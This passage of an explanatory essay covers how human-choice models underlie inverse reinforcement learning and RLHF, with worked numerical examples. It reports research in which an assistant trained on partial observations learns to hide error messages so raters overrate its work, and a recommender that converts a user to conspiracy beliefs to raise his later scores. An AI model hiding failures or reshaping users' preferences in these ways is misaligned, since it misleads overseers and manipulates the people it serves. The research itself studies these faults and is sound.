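| Noisy rationality | Any, if the best action is always the likeliest and every action has some chance | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

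By the weaker standard, assuming noisy rationality is much safer than assuming perfect rationality, and the table shows where it fails. If the café lover slips on 30 mornings in 100, she still chooses the café most often, so the machine correctly infers that she prefers it, whatever causes the slips. If she slips on 60, the machine infers the opposite preference. Assuming noisy rationality therefore works despite systematic biases, as long as they never make a worse option the most frequent choice.

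None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. Suppose doughnuts are worth 4 to the walker and the café 12, but she halves the value of a breakfast for each block she must walk to reach it. At the doughnut shop, the café is two blocks away, so she values it at only 3 and goes in for doughnuts. A machine that assumes perfect rationality and a discount factor of 0.9 per block infers that the café is worth less than 5. If it can have either breakfast delivered to her desk, it may order the doughnuts, which are worth 8 less to her than the café breakfast.

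These results require an exact match, but Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give roughly correct policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they later replaced the yes-or-no standards with a distance between reward functions and concluded that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". They also criticised Hong and colleagues' measure of error, because doubling all the rewards can greatly change the parameters without changing any decision, while rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 are almost equal but lead to opposite actions.

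The two groups' conclusions seem to conflict mainly because the groups seek different guarantees. Skalse and Abate want one that holds for every reward function the person might have. Hong and colleagues accept one that holds on average over data sets, and they exclude the worst cases by assumption. Neither approach shows how often real people resemble the worst cases. The 2025 Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues is some evidence that the problem arises in practice, since the human models that only maximised reward produced the worst assistants.

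### Mistaking a teacher for a passer-by

In an assistance game, a person may choose her actions to teach the machine. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for the machine to overlook this teaching or to assume the person is teaching when she isn't.

In their example, a robot watches someone to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is forbidden, she takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a person going about her own business is equally likely to take either, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot considers the two rules equally likely and then sees her take the pavement. The probability that the grass is forbidden rises to two thirds if the robot assumes she is going about her own business, and to one if it assumes she is teaching. A robot that fails to recognise a teacher is therefore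 less confident than it should be, while a robot that wrongly assumes teaching becomes certain of a rule that has a one-in-three chance of being false.

Milli and Dragan proved that this ordering holds in any game where person and robot share a payoff. Write $U_{\text{missed}}$ for that payoff when she teaches and the robot doesn't expect it, $U_{\text{none}}$ when she acts for herself and the robot expects that, and $U_{\text{imagined}}$ when she acts for herself but the robot expects teaching. Then

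$$U_{\text{missed}} \;\ge\; U_{\text{none}} \;\ge\; U_{\text{imagined}}$$

The left-hand inequality holds because teaching is supposed to improve the result when the robot doesn't expect to be taught. The right-hand one holds because, when the person acts for herself, no robot can do better than one that expects her to do so. A robot that mistakes a teacher for someone acting for herself therefore does at least as well as a robot that makes the opposite mistake.

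They also used recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Participants crossed a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Some only collected points, while others knew that a learner would study their route. When people were only collecting points, the robot that assumed no teaching inferred the dangerous colours more accurately than the one that assumed teaching. It even did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

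This happened partly because the teachers varied. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of them better than the ordinary model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the robot built on the teaching model still identified the rewards 90 per cent of the time and outperformed the one built on the ordinary model. Real teachers must therefore have differed from the teaching model in other ways too, which nobody has identified. The gains expected from teaching in assistance games depend on people teaching roughly as the machine's model predicts.

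### Options she never had

A machine can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, plainer packet that holds more. A machine that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

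Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across grids with patches of lava. They varied which routes each person could choose and which routes the machine's model treated as available. They then measured regret relative to what the machine would have done with a correct model of the person's options. Errors in the model often made no difference, and the median regret was zero for every type of error.

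Average regret was highest, at 2.06, when the best route was missing from the person's options and the person's and machine's lists each contained routes that the other lacked. It was 0.23 when the machine's list included the best route and all of the person's real options. Each average covers only 24 cases, and a few very high values, including one of 24.7, raised the average in the worst group.

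The worst cases arise when the person's choice looks like the worst one available. In one case, she could choose only between two long routes through lava and took the slightly better one. The alternatives on the machine's list were all shorter and crossed less lava, so it inferred that she liked long walks and lava, when in fact she disliked both.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest giving the machine a long list of options, so that it is less likely to leave out the poor alternatives she rejected. This protects against the lava mistake but not the peanut mistake, in which the machine wrongly includes a packet she never noticed.

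### Checking the model

Designers can test a human model by comparing its predictions with behaviour the machine didn't use to infer the reward. The machine that inferred with high confidence that the walker loves doughnuts predicts that she will visit the shop on about 73 of the next 100 mornings, with a standard deviation of about 4. She goes on 60, so something in its model is wrong.

A more flexible machine could pass this test and still be wrong. If it can also adjust $\beta$, it may infer that the walker slightly prefers doughnuts and chooses erratically, which predicts exactly 60 visits. The designers need held-out behaviour from a different situation to catch the mistake. Suppose she chooses the café nine times out of ten when she orders breakfast the evening before. The machine predicted four times out of ten, so the designers can see that its model of her is wrong.

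Steinhardt and Evans show that a model can predict someone's behaviour well on average and still be misleading. In their example, someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. The explanation that she enjoys boring work correctly predicts what she does on 99 of the 100 days, and a slightly inaccurate model of her real plan may do worse. But if she could take a short cut to the goal, the first explanation would wrongly predict that she carries on working. They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward.

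Milli and Dragan proved that a model that predicts behaviour better can infer rewards worse. The numbers in their proof can be illustrated with nine customers, three of whom prefer tea and six coffee. Two of the tea drinkers ask for tea, four of the coffee drinkers ask for coffee, and the other three customers say they don't mind. An accurate model predicts that a third of each group will say this, while an inaccurate one predicts a third of the tea drinkers and two thirds of the coffee drinkers. If the machine starts with even odds, the accurate model keeps them even for a customer who says they don't mind. The inaccurate model makes coffee twice as likely as tea, which is correct because two of the three customers who said this prefer coffee.

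The inaccurate model does better here only because its error offsets another one, the assumption that tea and coffee are equally popular. With the correct prior, the accurate model gives the right answer too. Designers therefore need to check the machine's prior as well as its model of the person, since correcting one error can leave the other with nothing to offset it.

Another precaution is to use several models of the person at once, as Steinhardt and Evans did with Alice. Suppose the machine gives equal initial weight to noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$ and to a model in which temptation leads the walker into the shop on 60 per cent of mornings whatever she prefers. Within noisy rationality, it treats a doughnut lover and a café lover as equally likely at first. After 100 mornings with 60 visits, the temptation model is about 112 times as probable as the hypothesis that she is a noisily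 rational doughnut lover. Under the temptation model her visits are no evidence of her preference, so the overall probability that she prefers doughnuts stays at about 50 per cent. The machine can therefore tell that it needs to ask her or look for other evidence, whereas with noisy rationality alone it would have been almost certain of the wrong answer.

This works only if one of the models is roughly right, so the machine also needs a way to detect when none of them fits. Freedman and colleagues point out that a choice the machine had treated as impossible is a clear sign of error, and recommend that it then return to a safe default policy. Error is harder to detect with noisy rationality, which assigns some probability to every option on the machine's list. If the machine estimates $\beta$ together with the reward, a poor fit appears as a low $\beta$, as when the noise-only model could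 explain Alice's nine days only as erratic behaviour.

A low estimate of $\beta$, however, may mean either that the person really is careless or that the machine can't represent what she cares about. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues studied the second problem, which they called hypothesis-space misspecification, in robots that learn from demonstrations and physical corrections. Milli and colleagues' obedience test uses a person's orders to check for the same problem. If the machine lacks a feature that matters to the person, observing her more won't help until somebody adds it.

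## How the same assumptions enter the training of language models

Chatbot developers also infer a reward function from people's choices. In their best-known method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, and developers need a model of how people choose to interpret the replies. Developers have used RLHF or a variant for ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

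### From a comparison to a reward

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) describes the usual training sequence. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then fine-tune it on instructions paired with suitable responses. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to score the preferred answers higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. Without the penalty, the model might earn high scores with ungrammatical text.

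The human model enters at the third step. Developers usually assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is noisy rationality with two options and $\beta = 1$.

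Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A recommends cold water and answer B recommends bleach, which would ruin the wool. The reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.6, so it predicts a 40 per cent chance that a rater will choose A. The rater chooses A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to her choice, which is 0.91 here. Training reduces this loss by raising A's score and lowering B's. If the scores move to 0.8 and 0, the predicted probability rises to 69 per cent and the loss falls to 0.37. If 80 raters in 100 choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is $\log(80/20)$, or about 1.39.

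The exponential returns in the fourth step. If $p_0$ is the fine-tuned model and $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty for leaving it, the best policy gives each answer $y$ a probability

$$p(y) \;\propto\; p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

This is Ortega and Braun's formula for a person who finds it hard to depart from habit, with the fine-tuned model in place of the habit. If that model gives answer A 30 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent, then with $\tau = 1$ RLHF raises A to 63 per cent.

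Fixing $\beta$ at 1 does little harm by itself. If the raters' true $\beta$ is 0.5, all the differences between the reward model's scores will be half their true size, which has the same effect as doubling $\tau$, which the developers choose anyway. The assumption causes more trouble when reliability varies from one kind of feedback to another, or when the raters' errors aren't random.

The shared formula does not show that laboratories took their methods from CHAI, because it is much older than the centre. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had already used it to train machines from human comparisons in 2017. CHAI hopes to bring its perspectives into mainstream AI research, and on its research page, it describes collaborations as key to doing so. Its researchers have, however, studied RLHF, and much of the work below comes from Berkeley.

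### One formula for many kinds of feedback

People tell machines what they want in other ways besides comparing answers. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret many of these as noisy choices from a set of options. To use their method, a designer specifies the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ and a *grounding function* $\psi$, which translates each option into machine behaviour. The probability that a person picks option $c$ is then

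$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

where $\xi$ is a course of behaviour and $r(\xi)$ its reward. The translation is necessary because a reward function can score a robot's path but not a sentence or the press of a button.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
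|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | That behaviour |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour she could have shown | That behaviour |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the machine did, or what she had expected it to do |
| Instruction | Every instruction she could have given | Any behaviour that fits the words |

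When a person compares two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta$ as a free parameter. For the off switch, it gives the same noisy rule as in the off-switch game, and the machine can apply what it learns from being switched off to later tasks.

Suppose a robot mower is heading for a patch of seedlings when its owner switches it off. Carrying on is worth 2 to her if she doesn't care about the seedlings and −3 if she does. Stopping is worth 0 either way. With $\beta = 1$, she would press the switch 12 per cent of the time if she doesn't care and 95 per cent of the time if she does. A mower that began with even odds should now be 89 per cent sure that she cares, and should steer around the seedlings tomorrow.

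Considering what else the speaker could have said also helps a machine interpret instructions. "Don't go into the water" is consistent with standing still all day, but someone who wanted that would have said so. However, the machine has to guess what the alternatives were, and a wrong guess leads to mistakes like the one about the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts.

Jeon and colleagues also connect the formula to Simon's satisficing. The exponential rule follows if the observer assumes only that someone's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average. The larger the shortfall, the lower $\beta$ is. A machine can combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, and each kind can have its own $\beta$.

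### The price of overestimating people

Researchers often set $\beta$ to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether this matters in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They simulated people giving demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops on a grid of 100 squares in four colours, and the machine had to learn the reward for each colour. One version of the machine assumed $\beta = 1$, while another first estimated $\beta$ from 20 pieces of feedback on tasks whose rewards it knew.

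When the simulated people were very erratic, the machine with the estimated $\beta$ had much lower regret, and did about as well as one given the true value. Overestimating $\beta$ did far more harm than underestimating it, because a machine that assumes mistakes are rare treats a single mistake as strong evidence against the true reward function. If a person picks the worse of two options that differ in value by 2, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of 12 per cent with $\beta = 1$, but only about 1 in 22,000 with $\beta = 5$, so the machine with the higher $\beta$ all but rules out the true reward function.

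Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend a low estimate of $\beta$ when in doubt. Underestimating $\beta$ hardly affected regret in their tests, but it made the inferred reward values less accurate. They also offer a proof that if a person never errs, the true reward function is among the most probable ones whatever $\beta$ the machine assumes. The guest from the previous section is a counterexample. If tea is worth 1 to her and she always accepts it, a machine that assumes any fixed amount of noise will assign the highest probability to 3, out of the three possible values.

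Estimating $\beta$ also helped with some systematic biases. For simulated people who were short-sighted and paid too much attention to the best moments, regret was 0.37 with the default and 0.11 with the estimate, on a scale where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is equal to acting at random. An exact model of both biases reduced regret to 0.05. For optimists, the estimate was no better than the default. The $\beta$ that best described them changed with the reward function, so an estimate from one task didn't carry over to the next.

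Using a single $\beta$ for all feedback causes a further problem if the machine can choose which feedback to request. A careful person's demonstration is very informative because she could have done so many other things. A careless person may take any of many uninformative paths, so the machine learns more from her choice between two well-chosen alternatives. In one simulation, people were erratic at demonstrating ($\beta = 0.1$) and very reliable at comparing ($\beta = 10$). A machine that assumed $\beta = 1$ for both requested the wrong feedback and performed worse as a result.

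Seven people then took part in a study, each giving 25 demonstrations, using slippery controls under time pressure, and 25 comparisons with no time limit. Estimating $\beta$ significantly improved what the machine learned from demonstrations, and improved it most when the machine chose which kind of feedback to request. It made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study shows that the effect can occur with real people, but it gives little evidence of its usual size, because the demonstrations were designed to be hard and the 35 trials came from only seven people. The method also requires people to pursue a reward function given to them by somebody else, so that the machine can count their mistakes.

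### Raters who see only part of the work

No value of $\beta$ can represent a rater who is reliably wrong because she lacks information. Lang and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, studied raters who see only part of what a system did. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages so that the rater sees a clean log.

In this illustration, a successful installation is worth 4 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −3 because she will waste time finding out that it failed. Skipping the installation is worth 0. If installations succeed half the time, installing openly is worth 1 on average and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.5.

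The rater sees a log that doesn't mention the installation. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it hides a failure and an 80 per cent chance that the assistant skipped the step, so she values what happened at −0.6. She values a log with an error at −2, so with $\beta = 1$ she prefers the log without an error 80 per cent of the time. Her feedback implies an average value of 1.7 for hiding errors and 1 for installing openly, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. This happens unless she suspects a hidden failure at least two thirds of the time. Changing $\beta$ affects how strongly she prefers the log without an error but never reverses her preference.

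Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where the system raises its apparent performance by making people overestimate it more. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the system sacrifices real value to stop people underestimating it. For example, if a rater takes silence as a sign that the assistant skipped a step, the assistant learns to print long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues proved that if what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, a policy that is best according to her feedback but not in reality must have at least one of these faults. The problem also affects methods that train on comparisons without a reward model.

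Lang and colleagues propose including the rater's beliefs in the human model. The machine then treats her choice as evidence about the value of what she thought had happened. Even with unlimited data, this can leave some rewards undetermined. If two outcomes look identical to her, her choices show only their average value, weighted by how likely she considers each. In tests with a simulated rater whose beliefs the machine knew exactly, the corrected method found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF failed. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the feedback did not determine the answer.

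Lang and colleagues proved that when the feedback does determine the rewards, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. Finding out what real raters believe is harder, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated task. The researchers suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about, or letting raters question the system about what it did.

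### Raters who disagree

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and train one reward model on all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is or which instructions she was following.

In their example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps Americans from low-income families pay for their studies. Suppose that 80 per cent of the raters are well off and would lose 1 unit of utility by reading about it, while the rest would gain 20. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 on average, but the well-off majority prefers the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher. The gap is the same for the wool jumper, where the 20 raters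 who chose bleach were wrong, so a model with a single noise parameter can't distinguish a mistaken minority from one with different needs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, provided the developers compare all pairs equally often. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Then 60 per cent of raters prefer A to each alternative, so A averages 60 per cent. B averages 70 per cent, because 40 per cent prefer it to A and all prefer it to C. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would win. Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can in other Borda elections.

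If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the learned ranking still matches average value. But in general, no method can recover average values from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers, not by how much.

Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that hidden context may matter. They tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. Some raters had judged which answer was more helpful, and others had judged which was less harmful. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content, and counted how often each model preferred the harmful answer.

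| Reward model | Judgements it learned from | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version judges each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, so an answer that is very helpful but also harmful gets a low score. It preferred harmful answers about half as often as the standard model did, but judged helpfulness slightly less accurately. These results are for reward models, and a chatbot trained with one might behave differently. Caution suits this dataset particularly well because the developers want to avoid answers that are both helpful and harmful. When the hidden context is a student's income, the range can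 reveal a disagreement, but somebody still has to decide whose interests should count for more.

### Prospect theory as a training objective

Ethayarajh and colleagues built a theory of human bias into training in a different way. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), doesn't need pairs of answers. It uses single answers that people have marked as good or bad, which are cheaper to collect. Let $\Delta$ be how much more probable training has made an answer, measured as a logarithm, and let $z_0$ be a reference point based on the average change across answers. For a good answer, KTO maximises

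$$v = \frac{\lambda}{1+e^{-k(\Delta - z_0)}}$$

and for a bad one it reverses the sign of $\Delta - z_0$. The numbers $\lambda$ and $k$ set the weight of the answer and the curvature. As in prospect theory, value depends on the distance from a reference point, and each further step counts for less. With $\lambda$ and $k$ both at 1, moving a good answer from 0 to 1 above the reference point raises $v$ from 0.50 to 0.73, while moving it from 5 to 6 adds less than 0.01.

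On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model. In one test, switching from DPO to KTO raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 40.0 to 53.5 per cent. KTO also tolerates some mislabelled examples, because an answer marked as good has almost no further effect on training if the model has learned to make it very improbable. But this may also stop the model from learning correctly labelled examples that are difficult.

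The robots described earlier used prospect theory to predict people's distorted choices, whereas KTO trains a model to maximize the distorted value. KTO also leaves out much of the theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues drop the distortion of probabilities, and by default they weight good and bad answers equally, although the typical person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. For most tasks, they recommend giving good answers equal or slightly greater weight overall. KTO's success shows that its value curve is useful for training, but it is weaker evidence that raters perceive answers this way.

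In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restored the distortion of probabilities. They had no measurements of how people perceive a language model's possible answers, so they assumed the same distortion as in gambles for money. With suitable data, their versions of several training methods did as well when trained on existing answers as the usual versions did when trained on fresh ones, which take longer to produce and score. For mathematics, they could collect fresh answers up to 64 times less often without losing performance. A program can mark mathematics without involving human perception, so at least part of the benefit probably comes from more stable training rather than a better model of people.

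Human comparisons are now one source of feedback among several. *Humanline* lists people, learned reward models and programs that check answers, and describes research as increasingly focused on tasks a program can check. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, can also learn from good-or-bad labels, and *MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO to make their answers more factual. These papers describe methods and don't establish how much of a commercial model's training still rests on human comparisons, or whether its developer models raters' errors explicitly. Developers who train a reward model on comparisons in the usual way still adopt the Bradley–Terry assumption, even if no person scores the later answers. A program can check a calculation without a model of human judgement, but developers can't write a program to check advice on whether to accept a job, so they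 still have to rely on somebody's judgement.

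## Whether people have stable preferences to learn

The methods described so far divide a person's behaviour into a reward function and a human model. Researchers argue at length about the human model, but most assume that the person has a reward function and that it stays the same while the machine learns it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine needs normative assumptions to find the right division, but a right division exists only if the person has a reward function.

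In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell acknowledges that people can be unsure what they like. His example is durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, and that he had not tasted. This kind of uncertainty fits his approach, since he could resolve it by tasting the fruit. Changing preferences are harder to deal with. If someone wants different things at 20 and at 60, a machine that serves her has to favour one or the other, and it may also be able to change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) builds on Russell's argument that a machine trained to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

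### Cake or fruit

Economists encountered these problems first, and for a long time they preferred to explain changes of mind without assuming that tastes change. In 1955 Robert Strotz studied why people plan to save for retirement, fail to do so and regret it. He attributed this to how they discount the future, and Carroll and colleagues describe how his approach shaped later work. The temptation model of the walker belongs to the same tradition because it holds her preference for the café fixed, although for ten minutes she may really want doughnuts more.

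Suppose the café displays cake and fruit on its counter and changes which one is in front from day to day. The walker takes the cake on 90 per cent of mornings when it is in front, and on 30 per cent of mornings when the fruit is. She can see both and knows how both taste. This is a framing effect caused by the layout of the counter.

A machine could treat the effect of the display as a bias. Let $\Delta$ be how much more she values the cake and $b$ the pull of the front position. With $\beta = 1$, the log-odds that she takes the cake are $\Delta + b$ when it is in front and $\Delta - b$ when it is behind. Her choices give log-odds of 2.20 and −0.85, so $\Delta$ is about 0.67 and $b$ about 1.52. Because $\Delta$ is positive, the machine would conclude that she really prefers cake.

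In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to define welfare from inconsistent choices without guessing what lies behind them. By their definition, the cake is better for her than the fruit only if she never takes the fruit when the cake is available, however the café arranges the counter. She sometimes takes each, so neither ranks above the other. If there is also a stale roll that she never takes when she could have cake or fruit, both rank above the roll. An assistant using this rule would know not to bring her the roll, but couldn't tell whether she would be better off with cake or fruit. Bernheim and Rangel also let an economist set aside choices if other evidence shows that the person misunderstood her options, as she might if the café had mislabelled the fruit. That exception doesn't apply here because she understood her options.

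Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 to the general practice of subtracting errors from people's choices to find out what they truly want. They argued that it assumes an inner rational agent whose consistent preferences are distorted by a psychological shell, and that no psychological evidence supports the existence of such an agent. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, the walker may still fancy whatever is in front, and she can fancy cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday without making a mistake in reasoning.

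Their objection counts against the machine's figure of 0.67. The figure averages two log-odds, so it measures her real preference only if that preference lies halfway between the ones she shows under the two displays. Nobody has seen her choose without a display. Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids this problem as long as it discards no choices, but then an assistant can't use it to decide which breakfast to bring. The objection is weaker when a person recognises her own error. Someone who misread a label will say so once she has tasted the fruit, and a smoker who says she wishes she didn't smoke has indicated which of her wants she would like a machine to serve.

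### A machine that can change what people want

An assistant may be the one arranging the counter, in which case it helps to create the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues, a Berkeley group that includes Russell and Dragan, extended the usual model of sequential decisions to cover this. Alongside the state of the world $s$, their model has a *cognitive state* $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as her tastes, beliefs and moods. The machine's action $a$ can change both, with probability

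$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each of a person's cognitive states has its own reward function, $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, which also scores events that happen while she is in a different cognitive state. When sober, for example, she can have firm views on whether anyone should hand her the car keys when she is drunk. If some policy is best under the reward function of every cognitive state she could reach, the machine can follow it. If no such policy exists, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*.

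In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. In that state, Bob scores each day of conspiracy theories at −100 and each day of being left alone at 10. As a believer, he scores them at 100 and −100. Suppose the system runs for ten days and maximises the total of Bob's daily scores, each given as he feels at the time. Converting him gives −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, while leaving him alone gives 100, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time are in effect scored this way.

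They compare eight notions of what it would mean for the system to be aligned with Bob.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converted | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converted | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Would keep him a believer if he started as one |
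| Natural shifts | The person as he would have developed without the system | Left alone | Can't help him do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with any influence on his development forbidden | Left alone | Forbids welcome influence too |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Left alone | Ignores later harm |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
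| Unambiguous desirability | Every cognitive state he could reach, each of which must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

Most of the notions protect Bob, but the paper has a second example with the same numbers. Diana is lying on the sofa scrolling on her phone and doesn't want her AI trainer to bother her. If it nudges her into exercising, she feels energetic and is glad of the nudges. A rule that uses only the scores has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so it either converts Bob and gets Diana to exercise or does neither. Treating them differently requires a judgement about which change is legitimate, which can't be read off the scores.

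Ignoring a person's future preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change them either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. An assistant that follows his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is unhappy every day.

Making the system plan less far ahead does not reliably help either. With a horizon of two days, converting Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, so the system leaves him alone. With three days, converting him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, so the system converts him. But a system that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because users click now and lose trust later, and only a longer horizon would take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues also prove a result for a simple class of problems in which a change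 of preferences is permanent. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best available without it, making the change will earn more real-time reward once the horizon is long enough.

An earlier study by Carroll, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), used a notion close to natural shifts. It inferred simulated users' preferences from their histories, assuming noisy rationality, and learned how those preferences change. Its baseline was how users develop when recommendations are random. The later paper points out that a person's natural development may be poor, and that Derek's assistant would still push him into poetry under this notion.

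According to Carroll and colleagues, the usual training of chatbots resembles final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that persuades the rater can therefore score as well as one that is right. The most careful alternative is unambiguous desirability, one of the paper's own proposals. It extends a test the philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggested for nudges, under which the person should approve both before and after. A language tutor might pass if the pupil wants lessons now and will be glad of them later. Bob's and Diana's systems both fail because in each case one version of the person objects.

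These are toy examples with invented scores, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often. They also simplify the problem by assuming that the machine already knows all the reward functions and how they change. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any notion of alignment is best in every case. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

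### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and rejects preference satisfaction as the general goal of alignment. Carroll is the Berkeley researcher who led the work on Bob and Diana, and his co-authors were at MIT, University College London and Cambridge.

They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. In their account, a person first evaluates her options by separate standards, such as beauty or honesty, then weighs those standards against one another as far as she can, and decides. A machine that learns only the resulting preference misses her reasons for it, so it will have trouble predicting what she would endorse in a new situation.

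Sometimes a person can't weigh two options against each other. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If she leans one way as often as the other, a machine that assumes noisy rationality infers that the two lives are worth the same to her, and that a slightly better salary abroad should decide the matter. But even with the better salary, she may still find neither option better. A reward function that gives each life a single number can't represent such preferences.

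Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against price. They also recommend resource rationality as a model of humans, partly because it gives more weight to decisions that a person thought about for longer. They object to general assistants that carry one reward function from task to task. Suppose an assistant expects a reward of 9 for sorting photographs and 5 for doing a tax return. If it adds up rewards over the whole day, it gains by steering its user towards the photographs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving such a system preferences about how to do whatever its user has asked for, but none about which requests it receives. They admit that they don't know how to build this at scale.

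Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with norms that suit a system's role. For a general assistant, the norm is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. It recognises that some choices are hard and helps her make them without deciding for her. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm other people on her behalf. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate these standards. They think chatbot developers already use something like these norms under another name, because developers ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they want for themselves.

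### What a defender of preferences can say

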